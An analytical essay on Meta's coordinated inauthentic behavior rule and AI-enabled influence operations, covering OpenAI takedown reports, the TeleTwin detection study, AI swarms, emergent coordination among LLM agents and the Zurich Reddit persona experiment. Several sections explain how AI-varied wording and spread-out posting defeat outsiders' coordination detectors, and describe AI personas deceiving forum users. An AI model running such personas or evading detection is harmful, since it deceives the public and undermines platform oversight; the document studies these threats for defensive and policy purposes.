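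Facebook did not dispute the facts of Zhang's story but rejected her account of its priorities. It said it had removed over 150 CIB networks, about half of them domestic networks in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Zhang compared this to answering a question about yesterday's dishes by saying that you always prioritize washing up. The removals show that Facebook did act against domestic operations, but they do not explain why the Honduras case took almost a year.

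There is better evidence for Meta's claim that it enforces its rule "agnostic of content or ideology". Colliver and colleagues noted that in July 2020 Facebook removed a network run by allies of Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, which had a combined audience of over two million. Facebook also removed a network in Africa run by people associated with the French military. François and Douek pointed out that France had been sending Facebook evidence about Russian operations in Africa while running its own. It counts in Facebook's favor that it acted against a government that was also one of its sources, but the case also shows how a government can use informal tips against a rival.

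Zhang's evidence supports Douek's argument less directly than it might seem to. The Honduran accounts were fake, and nobody at Facebook thought they were a borderline case. A sharper definition would not have made Facebook remove them sooner, though a deadline or an outside regulator might have.

### Real people who coordinate

Real supporters are harder to classify. In September 2020 Facebook and Twitter acted against accounts tied to Turning Point Action, an affiliate of Turning Point USA, after the Washington Post exposed the campaign. *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?* (McGregor, 2020) describes most of the messages as comments and replies, left on news posts, that cast doubt on the electoral process and played down Covid-19. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a marketing firm had recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters. The teenagers were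 real people, and if they had openly identified as supporters, the same comments would have looked much like ordinary campaigning.

A rule focused on fakery also misses real people who cause harm openly. Columbia Journalism Review cited a leaked internal Facebook report on the "Stop the Steal" campaign, which preceded the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The report concluded that Facebook's emphasis on fake accounts had kept the company from acting against real people who were plotting an insurrection.

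Facebook responded that September with a policy on coordinated social harm. In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021) said the policy applied to networks of mostly authentic users who organize to break Facebook's content rules repeatedly. Facebook could act against the core of such a network because the network's combined harm far exceeded that of any single post. The policy's first target, the German Querdenken network, opposed Covid restrictions and used both authentic and duplicate accounts. Facebook said its members had posted health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. It removed their accounts, Pages and Groups but did not ban all Querdenken content.

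This policy gives up much of what made the CIB rule attractive, because Facebook has to judge what people say before it can call their coordination harmful. SpaceDaily reported that David Agranovich, Facebook's threat disruption director, acknowledged that it is hard to separate "people who organically come together to organize for social change" from harmful networks. Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) objected that the removals, made days before a federal election, had no legal basis beyond Facebook's own standards. François and Douek added that Facebook had not defined "social" or "harm" and had not yet put the policy in its Community Standards.

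### Applying the definition to AI

Meta's published rule covers networks of inauthentic assets under the same control that are meant to deceive Meta or its users or to evade enforcement. CIB is the sophisticated form of this, relying on false identities. The table applies these definitions to five uses of AI on Meta's platforms. Verdicts marked "published rule" follow from the wording, and those marked "interpretation" are judgments about how it would apply.

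| Case | Coordinated? | False identity? | Likely verdict and why | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person runs 50 undisclosed AI personas | Yes, under one person's control | Yes | Inauthentic behavior, and CIB if Meta considers it sophisticated enough | Published rule for the violation; interpretation for the CIB label |
| 50 real supporters post AI-written text under their own names | Yes, but each controls their own account | No | Not CIB, because nobody poses as someone else | Published rule |
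| A labelled AI character | No, if it is a single account | No, if the label is easy to see | Not CIB, though a hidden sponsor would make this less clear | Interpretation |
| A personal agent posts for its real owner | No | No, if it posts as the owner | Not CIB, though very frequent posting could count as spam | Interpretation |
| Researchers run an undisclosed AI persona | No, unless they run several | Yes | One persona is probably just a fake account; several would be inauthentic behavior, even for research | Interpretation |

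None of these verdicts depends on whether AI wrote the text, which supports Meta's view that the rule can handle new tools. The uncertainty comes from the older questions Douek raised. For example, if a campaign paid the 50 supporters and told them to hide the payment, it's unclear from the rule's wording whether that counts as a false identity. The research case resembles a real one on Reddit, where University of Zurich researchers ran several undisclosed AI personas.

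### When the reporting company is the target

AI companies now make similar judgments, sometimes about operations that target them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI has a stake in these debates because it depends on data centers and wants more of them.

OpenAI called the first campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They generated comments and comic strips blaming data centers for rising household electricity costs, then posted them on X with links to real news stories about the prices a grid operator paid for power capacity.

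The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", criticized US trade and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked the campaign to X accounts whose supposed owners complained that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, a claim OpenAI called entirely false. None of those accounts appeared to post text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI based the link on public behavior. The accounts repeatedly amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once both groups quoted the same unrelated post within hours of each other.

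After such a report, Americans who oppose a local data center for their own reasons may have to answer the charge that they are repeating Chinese propaganda. Exposing influence operations has hurt real activists before. In its July 2018 takedown, Facebook deleted a protest's event page that several genuine organizers were helping to run. One of them said, "It's almost like Facebook has a disinformation campaign against us" (Silverman, 2018).

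OpenAI took some care to avoid this. It described the debate as legitimate, acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns about energy prices, and did not call the claims about electricity costs false. It also found no evidence that the data center campaign had meaningfully spread beyond its own activity, and rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. A company trying to discredit its critics would have reason to exaggerate the campaigns' reach. Still, OpenAI devoted a separate report to two campaigns with almost no audience, and it presented data centers as a foundation of American technological leadership. Readers who see only the headline will learn that operations linked to China are targeting American debates about AI without learning how few people noticed them.

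### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check only parts of these reports. Researchers who follow up a company's threat indicators can sometimes find connections the company missed, but they usually can't confirm that one person controlled a set of accounts, because the platform keeps the login and device records. The prompts that OpenAI relies on are also private. X appears to have suspended all the accounts that quoted the same unrelated post, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's screenshots for that part of the evidence.

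Facebook partly addressed this by letting selected researchers examine Pages before it removed them. Graphika, a network analysis company, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab had this access and could publish their own analyses. This allowed a second opinion, but only on networks Facebook had already found. François and Douek noted that platforms had not explained how they chose these partners. Twitter went further and put data on state-linked operations in a public archive, though by October 2021 it had added nothing for about eight months.

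Researchers also need to search for networks that no company has reported. CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram until Meta, its owner, closed it in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and nonprofit researchers, which leaves out most newsrooms. Their access matters for enforcement as well as oversight, because ISD found that press and other public reporting had prompted 12 of the 78 removals it studied.

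Zhang proposed a more direct test to the British committee. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, would have experts post prohibited material under controlled conditions and measure how much each platform caught. Her example was terrorist content, but a regulator could do the same with small networks of fake accounts. Since it would know how many it had planted, it could calculate a detection rate, which can't be calculated from a list of takedowns.

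## The case that AI lets operations escape a rule about fake account networks

AI could help an operation escape Meta's rule in two ways. The operation might run a network of fake accounts that breaks the rule but that nobody recognizes as a network. Better detection could solve this problem. Alternatively, the operation might reach people without such a network, in which case the rule itself mostly doesn't apply.

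### How outsiders find coordinated accounts

Outside researchers can't see who logs in to an account, so they look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. They represent each account by what it shares and when, score the similarity of every pair, and connect the pairs that score above a threshold. Then they look for dense clusters, because two unrelated accounts might share the same articles by chance but twenty are unlikely to all match one another.

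Suppose two accounts post 10 links each and have 8 in common. Their overlap is 8 of the 12 different links they posted, or 0.67, which is suspiciously high. If the operator has an AI give each persona its own wording and sources, so that the accounts have only one link in common, the overlap falls to 1 of 19, or 0.05, and the accounts look unrelated. One person still controls both, and login times, devices or payments may show this, but only the platform has those records.

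*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which operators of coordinated accounts were already adjusting posting intervals and imitating the language of genuine communities.

### A test with planted campaigns

Researchers rarely know for certain which real accounts are coordinated, so they can't easily measure how many their methods miss. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) solved this by planting fictional campaigns in an archive of 1.07 million real Telegram messages, without posting anything to Telegram itself. The messages came from 195 public channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. They published ten ordinary AI-written posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed the campaign's message.

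The researchers adjusted the scores for volume because large news channels publish many similar posts about the same events. They divided the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts. Two channels with 20 posts each and 8 matches would score 8/20, or 0.4, while two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 40 matches would score 0.04.

The table shows how well each method separated campaign channels from real ones. A score of 1 means every campaign channel ranked above every real channel, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

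| What the method compares | Campaigns that show the signal | Campaigns that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy each other | 0.36–0.53 when each has its own wording |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 when channels post together | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts out |
| Meaning of posts | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one vaguely worded post a day |

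Comparing links also worked perfectly when the channels shared a link but was useless otherwise. Comparing meaning held up much better, and it matched Russian posts with their English equivalents. But the scores for quiet campaigns are misleadingly high, because an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign.

Lowering the threshold would catch more campaign channels but also flag more real ones. To find 80 percent of the channels in the hardest campaign, the method would have flagged 16.6 percent of the real ones. Among the real channels, it flagged 30 percent of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli channels. The real channels at risk were mostly those that relay the same sources as their neighbors, so a platform that acted on these scores would penalize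 some political communities much more than others.

This is good evidence that AI weakens the methods available to outsiders, but little evidence that it weakens Meta's, since Meta can also compare devices and payments. Hiding also limits how much an operator can post. Ten channels that each carry one campaign post a day produce only 140 such posts in two weeks. That limit matters less to an operation that wants to influence a few specific people.

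### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that the problem will get much worse. It defines an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with persistent identities and memory. The agents pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Older networks relied on repetition and fixed scripts, which made their accounts look alike.

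Schroeder and colleagues expect the main harm to be false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, and they give more weight to opinions that look independent. A swarm could post the same view in many communities, in each community's own language, so that separate groups seem to have reached it on their own. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass individuals and to fill the web with text that later AI models learn from.

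They present these harms as conditional. They also cite research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns back. Nimmo would reply that the limit was distribution, and that cheaper personas don't automatically come with an audience. Swarms might build an audience by spending months inside a community, but no swarm is publicly known to have done this at scale.

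Schroeder and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Platforms would monitor traffic continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits.
- Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm.
- Stronger proof of identity would make fake accounts more expensive, while still allowing verified people to post anonymously.
- An "AI Influence Observatory" of researchers and civil society groups would collect evidence and publish incident reports.
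- Platforms would stop paying out revenue for swarm content and discount fake engagement in their rankings.

None of these requires platforms to decide which posts are true, so the proposal keeps the main idea behind Meta's rule. A swarm with one operator and many false identities would clearly break that rule as written. What Schroeder and colleagues doubt is whether platforms would notice it, and whether they would look hard enough without outside pressure, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. The identity proposal seems the most useful to me­—

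it raises the cost of every persona, however well the persona writes—but Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that millions of people lack identification and that dissidents often depend on anonymity.

### Agents that coordinate by themselves

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents would coordinate without human direction. They simulated a social network of 50 agents, including 10 operators instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. In one version, the operators knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met regularly to discuss results and agree on a strategy. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

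The agents coordinated in every version. When they knew only the goal, 82 percent of their re-shares were of one another's posts. This rose to 96 percent when they also knew who their teammates were, and holding meetings did not raise it further (94 percent). An operator may therefore need to give agents very little instruction to get an organized campaign.

However, the agents were easy to tell apart from ordinary agents. Their posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the ordinary agents, and the content they re-shared was about three times as similar. This counts against the idea that AI coordination is invisible by default. But Orlando and colleagues hadn't told the agents to hide, so the experiment doesn't show how similar they would look if they tried to avoid detection.

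In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram, with 100 AI agents modeled on real channels, and planted campaigns there. Every detection method failed, including the one based on meaning. The ordinary simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the campaigns didn't stand out. Schroeder and colleagues want to test detectors on simulated swarms, but those tests could be badly misleading unless the simulated public is as varied as a real one. Detection could fail for the same reason on real platforms if ordinary users have AI write more of their posts.

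### Whether people notice AI personas

Readers may not notice the AI personas that software misses. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people identified AI-written text with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. The best-known test outside a laboratory took place on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

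From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview forum. The forum's moderators later listed 13 accounts used in the experiment. Some posed as people with relevant personal experience, including a male rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

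The researchers wrote in their draft paper that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The public learned of the experiment only because the researchers told the moderators afterward, and the moderators announced it in April 2025. This is fairly strong evidence that AI personas can pass in a busy forum for months, though the forum's rules discourage users from accusing each other of bad faith, so some may have kept their suspicions private. Reddit also said it had detected many of the fake accounts, so a platform may find accounts that its users take for real people.

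The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Users had confided in or argued with invented people about subjects such as sexual violence. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the study impossible, that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know what such systems can do. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

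The draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by the "deltas" that users award to comments that changed their view. A delta can mark a small concession, and it doesn't show that the change lasted. People on this forum have asked to be persuaded, and many human commenters probably put in less effort than a system designed to win deltas. Since the researchers never published the full study, others can't properly check the comparison. The experiment is also weak evidence about swarms, because people reviewed the comments and the accounts were not trying to create a false consensus.

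A controlled test on a real platform would be the best way to settle this first argument. Much as Zhang proposed, a regulator could plant matched networks of fake accounts, some posting copied text and others using AI to vary it. If the platform caught both kinds equally often, Meta would be right that its behavioral and technical signals still work. The regulator would also need to vary whether the accounts shared devices and payments, because a platform might catch the networks only when operators carelessly share them.

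### Dark Clark and the research center

The second argument starts from operations that relied mainly on institutions and journalists instead of fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two of them.

The first was a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI called "Dark Clark". Its operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Through an invented person named Mia Clark, they hired, paid and directed local researchers (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The center published more than 60 articles. Much of this appeared to be original research by the employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it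 disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also had it produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. But Bot Mutiny reported that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material.

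OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five because of a hoax in Peru, not because of the research center. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and told schools in Lima by email to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

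The published stories and the politician's response are on the public record. Other claims depend on what the operators said, and OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

### Bogus Bylines and the fake journalists

"Bogus Bylines" was an Iranian operation, possibly run commercially for a client. Its operators invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. One outlet, the Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR.

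AI contributed more to the deception here. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped the operators write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. But one persona didn't have to persuade an editor, because it posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

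The same operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian for social media. The comments got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

### Planted stories compared with fake accounts

OpenAI concluded that campaigns to place false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI saw this pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed in two and a half years. Bogus Bylines is a useful comparison because the same operators tried both methods on similar subjects.

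But the ratings exaggerate how much we know about audiences. Getting articles into mainstream outlets raises an operation's rating even if hardly anyone reads them. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. The weak response to the comments, the official denials and the Polish politician's remarks are more direct evidence.

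Meta's rule covers only part of this activity. A fake author doesn't need an account on Meta's platforms to email an editor. When the outlet shares the article on its own Facebook Page, a real organization is posting its own work. Meta could still remove any fake accounts and Pages that promoted the article, as it did with the International Burke Institute, but the outlet's readers would still see the article online. Editors are better placed to stop this kind of deception, for example by checking that a new contributor exists.

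But this gap existed before generative AI. OpenAI compared the Social Research Center to a 2020 Russian operation, linked to the Internet Research Agency, that posed as an independent news outlet. It also said that both new operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Dark Clark therefore shows that an operation can succeed largely outside Meta's rule, but it is weak evidence that AI made this possible. Bogus Bylines is better evidence of a change, but it is only one case.

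Comparing readership of the planted articles with views of fake accounts' posts from the same operations would show whether the articles reach more people. To find out whether AI is responsible, news outlets could check the identities of their past freelance contributors and count how many false ones they accepted before and after good language models became widely available. If the number rose sharply, AI would be helping operators get around the rule, but if it stayed level, operators would be using an old method and AI would only be improving their English.
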